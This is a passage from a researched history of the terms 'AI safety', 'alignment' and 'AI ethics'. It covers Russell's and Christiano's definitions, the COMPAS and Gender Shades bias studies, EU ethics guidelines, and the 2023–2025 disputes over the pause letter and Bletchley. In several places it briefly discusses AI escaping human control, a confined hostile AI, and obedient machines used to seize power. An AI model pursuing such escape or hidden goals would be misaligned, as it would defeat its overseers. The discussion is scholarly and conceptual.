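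One reader objected that researchers thinking of driverless cars would agree to prevent accidents, then find that they had apparently endorsed a programme about superintelligence. The new term would get "fewer funny looks, but only by conflating and muddling the issues". Another foresaw computer science departments relabelling their existing work to attract money, as chemists had done with "nanotechnology". Krueger describes roughly the same drawbacks from the opposite perspective. The essay supports his general account, although it came after *Concrete Problems* and promoted a different word.

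The term "existential safety" has not clearly solved the problem. When Krueger argued for it in an online discussion in 2023, one participant replied that people would shorten it to "AI safety" again. Another expected even "existential" to weaken with use.

### How "alignment" spread

The word "alignment" has a separate history. Shapiro and Shachter used it in *User-agent value alignment* (2002) for a version of what economists call the principal-agent problem, in which one party delegates work to another with different values. Their agent was a technological device that could perceive and do only a few things, and they worked out the conditions under which its user could trust it. Few people cited the paper, and it is unclear whether Stuart Russell knew of it when he wrote about "the value alignment problem" in November 2014.

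In a debate on the website Edge, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, gave a mathematical reason to expect trouble from a powerful system. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) reprinted the main passages of his contribution. He argued that if the state of the world depends on n variables and the system's objective mentions only k of them, the system will often push the others to extreme values if that helps even slightly with the k. If people care about one of the neglected variables, such as the condition of a vase in a robot's path, they may hate the result. Russell therefore wanted the field to stop pursuing pure intelligence and to build intelligence "provably aligned with human values". The phrase was unfamiliar enough that an interviewer for Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015) asked him to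 explain it.

Russell had spoken of the human race's values, but when a contributor to Duck of Minerva, a blog about international politics, asked AI researchers whose values they meant, they typically answered "the user's values". In *The Value Alignment Problem's Problem* (2017), the contributor thought they meant something closer to a preference, in the economist's sense, than to anything of objective worth.

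MIRI's staff took up Russell's word "alignment" within about a year, and it gradually replaced "Friendly AI". Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, was slower to change. In 2016 his blog was still called *AI Control*, after Bostrom's control problem. He switched terms and renamed the blog in 2017, after Rob Bensinger of MIRI objected to "control" and suggested "alignment" in an email discussion. In April 2018 an academic in law and economics used "the AI alignment problem" to mean the gap between the reward a designer specifies and what the people concerned actually value (Hadfield, 2018).

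The word "alignment" then became part of a website's name. A trial version of the AI Alignment Forum opened in July 2018, replacing an earlier forum for technical work, according to the reference entry *AI Alignment Forum*. Habryka (2018) launched the full site on 29 October with the post *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*. Its builders, who also ran the discussion site LessWrong, said their first priority was averting catastrophe from unaligned AI. This purpose was much broader than the technical problem that gave the forum its name. Russell, meanwhile, went back to "control" for the subtitle of his 2019 book.

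### Trying to do what the operator wants

Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, proposed a narrow definition in which an AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. He compared it to a devoted human assistant. An assistant who buys apples for someone who prefers oranges, believing that person likes apples, is still aligned because the mistake comes from a lack of knowledge, not a bad motive. Teaching the assistant more about fruit would make it more useful but no more aligned. The definition also excludes restraints, such as locking a hostile AI in a secure box, because they manage bad motives rather than prevent them.

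Yudkowsky had described the field far more broadly, as the study of how to develop advanced AI so that running it produces good outcomes in the real world. In the discussion of Christiano's post, one critic defended this older usage, arguing that "alignment" had replaced "Friendliness", a term that always included working out what people ought to value. The critic objected that the narrow definition excluded this work from the field and implied that it could wait. The critic worried that a well-meaning AI might meanwhile ruin human values by accident, for example by inventing irresistible entertainment or giving people persuasive but wrong philosophical arguments.

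Christiano answered that the broad definition covered too much, because an AI that predicts the world more accurately also tends to produce better outcomes, so the definition could not separate alignment from ability. He wanted a word for the question of motive because he thought it was a distinct problem that would need its own methods. He had written that the excluded problems were less urgent, but he conceded that nobody should use a definition to settle priorities by implication.

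The dispute was not settled. Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that he meant "intent alignment", a phrase that leaves "alignment" free for other uses. His undated note about funding, *AI alignment topics*, defines AI alignment more loosely, as building systems that "robustly advance human interests". A commenter on *The goal of alignment is that the AI does not kill everyone* doubted that the term had ever referred exclusively to existential risk.

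The case of a malicious operator shows most clearly why the definitions matter in practice. *Concrete Problems* mentions a criminal who trains a "smart hacker" system to break into a website. If the system tries to do what the criminal wants, it is aligned in Christiano's sense. The break-in is also not an accident in the sense of Amodei and colleagues, because the designer intended it. The website's owner and users would still call the system unsafe. Conversely, a hostile AI whose owner keeps it securely confined is unaligned but does no harm, at least for a while.

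In a handbook on AI governance, Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment, with the operator's goals, from social alignment, with the interests of everyone affected. For social alignment, they want authorities to enforce existing norms on developers and operators and to design new norms for AI systems. *AI Alignment is a dangerously overloaded term* offers the labels "aimability", for getting an AI to do what somebody intends, good or bad, and "goalcraft", for choosing goals that lead to good outcomes. According to the paper, nearly all technical work on alignment is about aimability. Progress on aimability alone would help criminals as much as anyone else.

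### What the words promise about control

Nate Soares, a colleague of Bensinger's at MIRI, objected to the word "safety" because he thought people took "AI safety" to mean that humanity wins if someone builds a safe but useless machine, or that nobody should ever run a risk. Existing AI systems already don't destroy the world. He thought the difficulty was building one that is both safe and powerful enough to end the period in which somebody else might build a dangerous one. He considered even that only part of the aim, which was for AI to make the long-term future go well.

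This complaint does not describe safety engineers, who look for an acceptable level of risk in machines that have to do a job. Soares's own standard would surprise them more. Following Yudkowsky, he counts an advanced AI as "safe" if switching it on has no more than a 50 percent chance of killing over a billion people. He sets the bar so low because he thinks the hard part is reaching even that level, and that anyone who managed it could probably reduce the danger much further.

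*Concrete Problems* uses "accidents" and "safety" in a sense that presents control as a matter of degree, which engineers can improve through testing and careful design. "Alignment" suggests a problem that somebody might solve for good, after which nobody would need to restrain the machine. "Existential safety" names an outcome but no method, so banning certain systems could count as a way of achieving it. Krueger describes existential safety as a problem for society as well as for engineers.

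The technical terms made it easy to overlook the control of AI development as a whole. In the essay that popularised "value alignment", Russell observed that nobody in the field was calling for regulation of basic research, and he agreed that such regulation would be infeasible and misdirected. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger warns against treating the technical problem as the entire problem, since companies could align their systems perfectly with profit and a small group could use obedient machines to seize power. He also complains that people say "aligned" when they mean "seems aligned to us", although nobody has a reliable way to check what goals a system has.

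By then "alignment" had acquired a commercial use. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could continue a piece of text but did not reliably follow instructions. To get a translation of "apple", a user might type a list of fruits with their French names and leave the last one blank. Krueger credits alignment techniques with turning this kind of model into a product that anyone could use. The alignment problem now became central to the work of many AI researchers who had dismissed it as nonsense, but they began to use "alignment" to mean getting a model to do what people want, whether or not the model's own goals match. Krueger's 2021 doctoral thesis still described "alignment" as the term more specific to existential risk. Five years later a researcher told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff".

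## AI ethics becomes a language for research and policy, 2016 to 2022

In May 2016, the American news organisation ProPublica reported on a program that courts were already using. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published a month later, left fairness and privacy aside, and people who studied harms in those areas came to call their work AI ethics. Unlike the machine ethicists of the 2000s, they had little interest in giving machines moral judgement, and instead asked how a system was affecting people and who had decided to use it.

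### A risk score in Florida

COMPAS is a commercial program that rates from 1 to 10 how likely a defendant is to offend again. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, its maker, Northpointe, based the scores on 137 questions, answered by defendants or from their criminal records, and kept the calculations secret. Broward County in Florida used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

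ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the test. The reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people the county had rated in 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 rated before trial, and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. They treated any score above 4 as a prediction of re-offending, and counted a new arrest within two years as re-offending. Their comparison of errors covered 7,214 people.

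The program was about equally accurate for black and white defendants, but it tended to rate black defendants too high and white defendants too low. Among defendants who were not arrested again, 45 percent of black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23 percent of white defendants. Among those who were arrested again, 48 percent of white defendants had received a low score, compared with 28 percent of black defendants. The law-review article *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) credits ProPublica with starting the public debate on such tools.

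Northpointe, which later renamed itself equivant, rejected the charge of bias. Its *Response to ProPublica* argued that the reporters had ignored the different rates at which black and white defendants re-offend. ProPublica's own figures give this reply some support. Among defendants with medium or high scores, 63 percent of black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants were later arrested again, so such a score meant nearly the same likelihood of a new arrest for both groups.

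A made-up example shows that both sides had a point. In Northtown, 500 of 1,000 defendants will re-offend, and in Southtown, 300 of 1,000 will. Suppose that in each town, a program flags 60 percent of the future re-offenders, and 60 percent of the people it flags re-offend.

- In Northtown it correctly flags 300 people. It must therefore flag 500 in all, including 200 of the 500 who would have stayed out of trouble (40 percent).
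- In Southtown it correctly flags 180 people and flags 300 in all, including 120 of the 700 who would have stayed out of trouble (17 percent).

Statisticians soon proved more generally that if two groups re-offend at different rates and prediction is imperfect, no score can be equally reliable for both groups and also have the same rates of false positives and false negatives in both.

Somebody therefore has to choose which equality matters most. A judge may want a score to mean the same for everyone, while a defendant who would not have re-offended has more reason to care about false alarms. Arrests are a doubtful measure of crime, because they depend on whom the police watch. ProPublica's data was also flawed. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that the reporters had kept too many re-offenders in their two-year sample, which inflated the re-offending rates but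 did not change the gap in false alarms.

### Whose faces the software misread

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three products that guess from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. Two existing collections of test photographs were of little use to them, because about 80 percent of the people in one and 86 percent in the other had lighter skin. They collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers then compared the products' error rates, in percent:

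| Product | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

A company could have truthfully advertised the roughly 90 percent accuracy in the first column while its product misclassified up to a third of darker-skinned women.

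The African portraits were on the whole less sharp than the European ones, which might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were as sharp as the European ones and showed people of many skin types. They found the same pattern, and all of Microsoft's errors there were on photographs of darker-skinned women. They could not say exactly why, since skin colour might matter in itself or might go together with facial features and styles of dress that were rare in the companies' training photographs.

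The two researchers presented their results at the first Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency (later renamed FAccT), held on 23 and 24 February 2018. Earlier that month, two associations of computer scientists held the first Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) in New Orleans. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) write in *Studying People to Study AI* that AI ethics grew out of older research on the social effects of algorithms and gained momentum when systems in use began to do visible, documented harm.

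### Someone chose to use it

The researchers who met at these conferences thought of harm as something that happened to identifiable people, often more to some groups than to others. They traced it to people and institutions. For example, the sellers of the face software had published no figures on its accuracy, and Broward County had bought a formula that no defendant could inspect.

Controlling the machine seemed hardly worth discussing, because COMPAS could not resist anyone and the county could stop using it at any time. The remedies were accountability, redress and not using the software, and these can conflict. Buolamwini and Gebru define accountability as reporting results for each group and working to close the gaps. They add that it should include ways for people to consent and to seek redress, but leave those aside. A company could meet most of this definition by training its software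 on more varied photographs. But face recognition that works equally well on everyone is also better for surveillance, and some critics wanted nobody to use it. In May 2019, San Francisco banned its police and other city agencies from using it.

The assumption that somebody could decide against a system was sound for a county's risk score. It is weaker for a program that anyone can download, or that thousands of organisations build into their own products, because no single decision will withdraw it. The assumption also does not cover a machine capable of evading its operators, which was the case that worried Bostrom. And a system that a sheriff can control may be outside a defendant's control, because defendants usually have no say in whether a court consults the score.

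### Eighty-four sets of principles

Companies and governments took up the word "ethics" quickly. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents that set out ethical principles for AI, 88 percent of them published after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. More than a third came from the United States and Britain, and no country in Africa or South America had issued one of its own.

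No principle appeared in all 84 documents. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73, followed by justice and fairness (68), avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). Only 14 documents mentioned sustainability, and six mentioned solidarity, for instance with workers who might lose their jobs.

Documents that used these same words differed on what a principle meant, why it mattered, to whom and to what it applied, and how to carry it out. Data protection offices and non-profits mainly proposed audits to make AI transparent, whereas companies mostly proposed technical solutions. Some documents held developers responsible for harm and others held whole industries responsible, and they differed on whether a machine could ever be accountable. Principles could also conflict. Software that treats everyone fairly may need data about more kinds of people, but privacy requires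 that those people be able to withhold it.

Jobin and colleagues classed "safety" and "security" as terms for avoiding harm, alongside "precaution" and "prevention". The ethics guidelines they collected included OpenAI's charter and the principles of the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2015 open letter. In 2019, then, ethics could serve as the general name, with safety as one of its parts, which does not fit an account in which people spoke of ethics first and safety afterwards.

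### Trustworthy AI, and the law

The European Commission asked a group of 52 experts to write guidelines for what it called trustworthy AI, and published them on 8 April 2019. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta found the guidelines unusually concrete. For example, developers were supposed to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before building it, though compliance was voluntary.

Klöver and Fanta counted 26 representatives of companies and their lobbying associations in the group, along with four experts in ethics. One of the four was the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger. He and Urs Bergmann, who worked on algorithms for the online clothes shop Zalando, had the task of drafting "red lines", meaning things nobody in Europe should do with AI. They proposed to rule out:

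- research on autonomous weapons;
- scoring citizens on their behaviour;
- automatic identification of people by their faces;
- AI systems that conceal what they are.

Industry representatives successfully pushed to remove the phrase "red lines" and the word "non-negotiable". The final text instead asks developers to weigh and document "tensions" between principles.

Metzinger thought the phrase "trustworthy AI" was "conceptual nonsense", because only people can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He still called the guidelines the best in the world on their subject. In an interview with the German magazine Forschung & Lehre (2021), he defended the idea behind them partly on commercial grounds. He argued that Europe had lost much of the technological race to America and China, but could sell AI that people had ethical reasons to trust.

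In May 2019, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted non-binding AI principles that six other governments also endorsed. The principles call for fairness, transparency, accountability, benefits for people and the planet, and AI that is "robust, secure and safe". The G20 group of large economies adopted the same principles a month later, also without binding force.

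Europeans already had some enforceable rights. Since May 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation had allowed people, with exceptions, to refuse important decisions that a machine makes alone. In April 2021, the Commission proposed the Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in 2024. Three of Metzinger's four red lines appear in it in some form. The act bans certain kinds of social scoring, restricts police use of live face recognition in public places, and requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a machine. It does not cover military systems, so it leaves out the fourth red line, autonomous weapons.

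### The charge of ethics washing

Before the guidelines appeared, critics had begun to suspect that companies liked ethics because nobody could enforce it. *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (Wagner, 2018) called ethics "the new 'industry self-regulation'" and credited the lawyer Chris Marsden with the term "ethics washing". Wagner recalled a conference at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team stressed how ethically the company behaved. DeepMind had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, which the team member blamed on the British government.

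Wagner made a more precise argument against the European Commission, which planned to base its ethics guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. He argued that people can already claim those rights in law, so restating them as ethical advice risks making them look optional. He asked why the Commission did not simply apply the charter to digital technology.

He did not reject ethics altogether, and proposed six minimum conditions for taking an ethical initiative seriously:

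1. It involves the people concerned early and regularly.
2. Somebody independent oversees it from outside.
3. It explains how and why it reached its decisions.
4. It has a stable list of standards, and can justify choosing those over others.
5. It does not put ethics in the place of fundamental or human rights.
6. It states how its commitments relate to the law, and what happens if the two conflict.

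In a talk reported by Times Higher Education, Metzinger defined ethics washing as cultivating ethical debate to delay or avoid regulation. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, whose lobbying association DIGITALEUROPE represents the large technology companies, saw the expert group differently. In the association's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), she called the group's work a breakthrough and praised the diversity of its members.

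The legal scholar Elettra Bietti replied to the critics in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020). She agreed that companies used ethical language to fend off regulation, but thought some critics had begun to treat moral philosophy as public relations, which she called "ethics bashing". She argued that both sides wrongly saw ethics only as a tool for some other purpose. To say that a company ought to obey a law, or that a law is unjust, is already to make a moral argument, and that argument needs to be made well.

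The evidence for delay is fairly good. The expert group was also supposed to advise on legislation, and according to Klöver and Fanta it suspended that discussion in November 2018 to finish the guidelines in time. If industry hoped that voluntary ethics would prevent a law, it failed, since the Commission proposed a law two years after the guidelines. Nobody has shown whether the guidelines postponed the law or prepared the ground for it, and they may have done both.

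### Timnit Gebru and Google

Timnit Gebru's dismissal, or resignation, from Google tested whether ethicists could criticise their own employer. She had joined the company after *Gender Shades* and led its Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In 2020 they and colleagues outside Google wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about large language models, which produce fluent text and which Google was building for its own products. The paper warned that training these models used a great deal of energy, that they absorbed prejudices from the internet, and that readers would mistake their fluency for understanding.

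Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. She said she would if the company told her who had reviewed it and how. Otherwise, she would agree on a date to leave. She also emailed a group of colleagues, criticising how Google treated women and minorities. In early December 2020, the company replied that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, and that parts of her email were inappropriate for a manager.

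Gebru said Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran the company's AI research, told staff that she had made demands and that the company had respected her decision to resign. He said the paper had arrived for review a day before its deadline, though reviewers needed two weeks, and that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Her team answered that Google often approved papers with less than two weeks' notice. More than two thousand employees signed a protest letter. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologised for the distrust her departure had caused, but did not say the company had been wrong to part with her. In February 2021, Google also dismissed Mitchell, accusing her of moving confidential files out of the company. The paper passed independent review, and she and Gebru published it at FAccT the following month.

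Whether Gebru resigned is partly a matter of employment law, and Dean's criticism of the paper may have had some merit. Wagner's conditions offer a way to judge the case without settling either point. Google's review had no independent oversight, and the company would not tell Gebru who had assessed her work. Even if every reviewer acted in good faith, outsiders could not tell whether reviewers objected to poor scholarship or to bad publicity. Gebru founded an independent research institute a year later.

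### "Near-term" and "long-term"

By this time, many people used "ethics" for work on near-term problems, such as biased risk scores, and "safety" for work on long-term ones, such as machines more intelligent than people. They often drew this distinction with hostility. Baum (2016) quotes Kate Crawford of Microsoft calling superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Krakovna (2018) had heard this complaint so often that she asked, in *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, which resources the two efforts were really competing for.

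The Commission's expert group had the same quarrel. Metzinger and others, with some drafting help from the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, wrote a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems that become conscious or escape human control. Metzinger conceded that such outcomes were very unlikely but didn't think that was a reason to ignore them. Two other members, the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave the group if the section stayed. It was reduced to a footnote recording that some members took these risks seriously and many others thought them unrealistic.

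In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) called the division a mistake. They argued that people who worry about the distant future should care about present policies and collaborations, because these may shape what happens later. People who work on present harms could in turn use the other group's forecasts and contingency plans.

A year later, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, showed that the two labels ran together four separate questions:

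- how advanced the AI systems in question are;
- how far in the future their effects lie;
- how certain the effects are;
- how extreme they would be.

A near-term system can have long-term effects. A risk score like COMPAS is a simple program, but if courts rely on it for decades, it may deepen inequality in ways that are hard to reverse. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought such cases had received too little attention because they belonged to neither camp.

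The labels also led people to misread each other. Oren Etzioni had argued against Bostrom by citing a survey in which most experts did not expect superintelligence soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom had never said it was coming soon. In Prunkl and Whittlestone's view, Etzioni and Bostrom disagreed about whether work on the danger was already important and feasible, but a dispute about dates kept them from discussing that.

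Shorter forecasts later undermined the labels further. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), Häggström recalls that in 2020 the most respected forecast put AI powerful enough to transform civilisation about three decades away. Four years later, many forecasts were under ten years. He writes that calling something "long-term" when leading experts think it may happen within the decade "invites confusion", and he proposes dropping the term. Häggström says his sympathies lie mostly with AI safety, but his objection holds even if the forecasts are wrong. When informed people disagree about whether a danger is five or fifty years away, calling it "long-term" favours one side of the dispute. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) still sorts risks into short-term, mid-term and long-term, although the organisation says it takes all of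 them seriously.

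## The dispute over what counts as AI safety, 2023 to 2025

Until 2022, researchers who studied AI's present harms and researchers who feared far more capable machines argued mostly with each other. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public, and within a year heads of government were promising "AI safety". The term's meaning now mattered to people outside the field, because governments were about to spend money and choose advisers for AI safety.

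### The pause letter and the extinction statement

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked governments to force a pause if the laboratories did not agree to one quickly. The signatories feared propaganda, mass unemployment and "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". They also wanted new regulators, legal liability for harm, a way to tell synthetic media from real, and public money for technical safety research. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 1,000 early signatures, and the total later passed 31,000.

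During the pause, laboratories and outside experts were to write rules that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". That standard comes from criminal law and is far stricter than safety engineers' standard of tolerable risk. A footnote cites as precedent the OECD's principle that AI should not "pose unreasonable safety risk", which is much closer to the engineers' standard.

The signatories also rejected the assumption, shared by most earlier writers on the subject, that nobody could slow the development of AI as a whole. In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), the organisers stressed how little they were asking for, since most AI research could continue, as could the use of any system already on the market. No major laboratory announced a pause.

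The second public appeal, on 30 May, was a single 22-word sentence saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like reducing the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no one from Meta's leadership. A preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), said that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a short statement might help. The announcement *Statement on AI Extinction* expressed the hope that the statement would make such concern a respectable opinion to hold.

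The sentence supplies little more than the harm, one of the four parts of a frame. It gives no cause, no view on whether anyone can control AI, and no remedy beyond making the risk a priority. This probably made it easier to sign for chief executives who did not intend to pause AI development. In its press release, the Center also called it crucial to address the harm AI was already doing. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, said that governments and the AI industry must confront the risk to human existence while also dealing with immediate risks such as misinformation. The word "safety" appears in the name of the organisation behind the sentence but not in the sentence itself.

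### Bletchley and the first institutes

The British government put £100 million into a new Foundation Model Taskforce in 2023 and invited other governments to an AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on a declaration there.

A discussion paper for the summit sorted the dangers into societal harms, misuse and loss of control. Fearnley and Habli report that the societal harms included bias, unfairness and disruption of the labour market. The declaration was similarly broad. John Tasioulas, who directed Oxford's institute for ethics in AI, complained that it stretched safety beyond catastrophe and "threats to life and limb" to "pretty much all values under the sun", including human rights and the United Nations' development goals.

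Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, used the occasion to announce an AI Safety Institute, which grew out of the taskforce. The United States announced its own institute that week. In a speech coinciding with the summit, Vice President Kamala Harris said that governments must address "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals and vulnerable groups.

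Both institutes received wide mandates. An early British government text, quoted by Fearnley and Habli, listed a system's psychological effects, its influence on democracy, its "biased outputs and reasoning" and "systemic discrimination" as relevant to safety. According to Albergotti's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* (2024), the American institute's remit ran from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024) records that a committee advising the White House still urged the institute to treat safety as "an expansive field". These mandates gave people who studied discrimination a claim to a place in an AI safety institute, but they do not show how either institute divided its staff and budget.

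### "Not with the artifacts but with their builders"

The pause letter's first footnote cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the paper at the centre of Timnit Gebru's departure from Google, alongside Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) did not welcome the association. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as marking synthetic media, but thought that fearmongering and hype overshadowed them.

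They first objected to the letter's language, arguing that calling a program a "powerful digital mind" makes people believe it has a mind. People then trust what the program produces, they said, and blame the program when it does harm. They wrote that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders."

Gebru and her co-authors also complained that the letter addressed none of the harm already under way, including the exploitation of workers, the taking of other people's data, the flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. Some workers had developed post-traumatic stress from filtering AI systems' outputs, and artists had seen companies profit from their work without permission. They wanted people like these to have a say in policy, and they wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their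 products generate.

Margaret Mitchell, who also co-wrote the paper, told Reuters that the letter did not make clear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have", she added.

Part of this criticism is unfair. The letter did ask whether machines should "flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth", and it proposed liability for harm. But it did not mention exploited workers or artists, and it treated most of the damage as still to come.

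The two groups agreed more than their tone suggests. Both denied that unelected technology leaders should decide the future of AI, and both thought that society could overrule them. Gebru and her co-authors called the race between companies "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive", which regulation could change. The groups disagreed mainly about the machines' abilities. If talk of human-competitive intelligence was hype, a pause would only advertise the products, but if it was accurate, a company could disclose all its training data and still build something it could not control. The premise that such intelligence was imaginary has become harder to defend, though the argument about who is responsible holds however capable the machines become.

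Critics have continued to argue that fear of future machines crowds out accountability now. In 2025, AlgorithmWatch pointed to $336 million that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety research focused on alignment. In its view, treating superintelligence as destiny puts that subject above democratic government, corporate accountability and the limits of the environment. The figure shows a large priority, but not that anyone would otherwise have spent the money on present harms. (Researchers have since tested by experiment whether talk of extinction distracts the public.)

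In a *TIME* article that Data & Society summarises, the engineer Heidy Khlaaf saw a contradiction in claiming that future AI is dangerous enough to need regulation while existing harms need none. She argued that if people cannot prevent discrimination or AI-assisted cyberattacks today, they are badly prepared to trace and control larger effects later. On this argument, someone worried about extinction has a reason to study present harms, because they are a test of whether control works.

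### The ideologies behind the field

In 2024, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres extended the criticism of the pause letter to the people behind the field. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Adherents of the first four look forward to technologically enhanced people, superhuman machines or the settlement of space. Rationalists try to reason better, and effective altruists try to do the most good with limited resources. Longtermists hold that the effects of actions on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

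*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises the case made by Gebru and Torres, who trace these movements back to eugenics through transhumanism, which twentieth-century eugenicists first developed. They argue that the movements also share a preoccupation with intelligence, a belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will bring either paradise or doom, and tens of billions of dollars in funding from billionaires. In their view, companies racing to build AGI can call themselves "AI safety" organisations while they sell unsafe products and gather power. A page from Gebru's own institute, DAIR, also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, describes this as using the language of safety "to evade accountability".

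Their paper also makes an engineering argument that does not depend on the history of eugenics. Engineers can test a product once they know what it is for. A guard on a rotating blade, for example, has one purpose, and a tester can open it a thousand times to check that it works. Nobody can test a machine that is supposed to do everything in this way, because its makers have not defined its proper uses. Gebru and Torres conclude that such a machine is inherently unsafe and that engineers should build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead. A defender of general systems could answer that testers can still look for particular abilities, such as giving usable instructions for a weapon. Such tests are a sensible precaution, but they can find only the dangers that somebody has thought to look for.

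In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan concedes that the label helps outsiders see what people in Silicon Valley assume. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will lead to deaths, yet both believe that AI will largely determine the future. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all. An effective altruist may fear advanced AI without wanting to become posthuman. Concern for people not yet born is also ordinary, since anyone who accepts higher fuel prices to limit climate change shares it.

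Brennan sees the real disagreement as factual. People who think AI may cause human extinction within 30 years will worry about AI, while others will worry more about something else. Brennan also notes that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which is close to what Yudkowsky wants.

This is a good answer to the argument about the belief's origins, because a belief can have ugly ones and still be true. It is a weaker answer to the charge against companies, because a company can use its employees' sincere fear of extinction to avoid questions about its present conduct.

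### Widening the word, or refusing it

In *AI safety on whose terms?*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) contested the meaning of "safety" but kept the word. Seth Lazar is a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson had led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. They noted that companies were reportedly investing in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products. They argued that making advanced AI safe also requires protecting human rights, social justice and democracy, and that purely technical research cannot achieve this safety.

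They called for a "sociotechnical" approach, which means studying a system together with the people and organisations around it. For example, a program that ranks emergency patients is safer in a hospital where nurses feel free to overrule it, but testing the program alone would not show this.

Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, argued that people who oppose AI's present harms should be wary of the word "safety", even in its wide sense. He drew on the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's history of American policing. In the 1940s, the Truman administration promised a "right to safety" to protect Black Americans from white mobs. It defined this right as freedom from "lawless violence", which implied that violence was acceptable if it followed proper procedure. According to Murakawa, reformers ended up modernising the police and asking whether each arrest or execution met the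 rules.

Chen expected something similar with AI. Activists who wanted to challenge constant surveillance, or employers' growing power over workers, would end up discussing audits and reporting requirements. His precedent comes from a very different field and shows only that this can happen. But the earlier dispute over face recognition gives the worry some support, since companies could make their software fairer without answering critics who wanted nobody to use it.

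### Yudkowsky's charge

People who feared extinction had their own objection to the wide meaning. In March 2024, Yudkowsky told Albergotti, technology editor of the news site Semafor, that "you want different names for the project of 'having AIs not kill everyone'" and for making banks' AI systems lend fairly. He thought different problems generally call for different thinking. He said most people who worked on AI bias had been scornful of extinction risk, and he guessed that they were broadening every word for work against extinction "in an effort to kill anti-extinction efforts".

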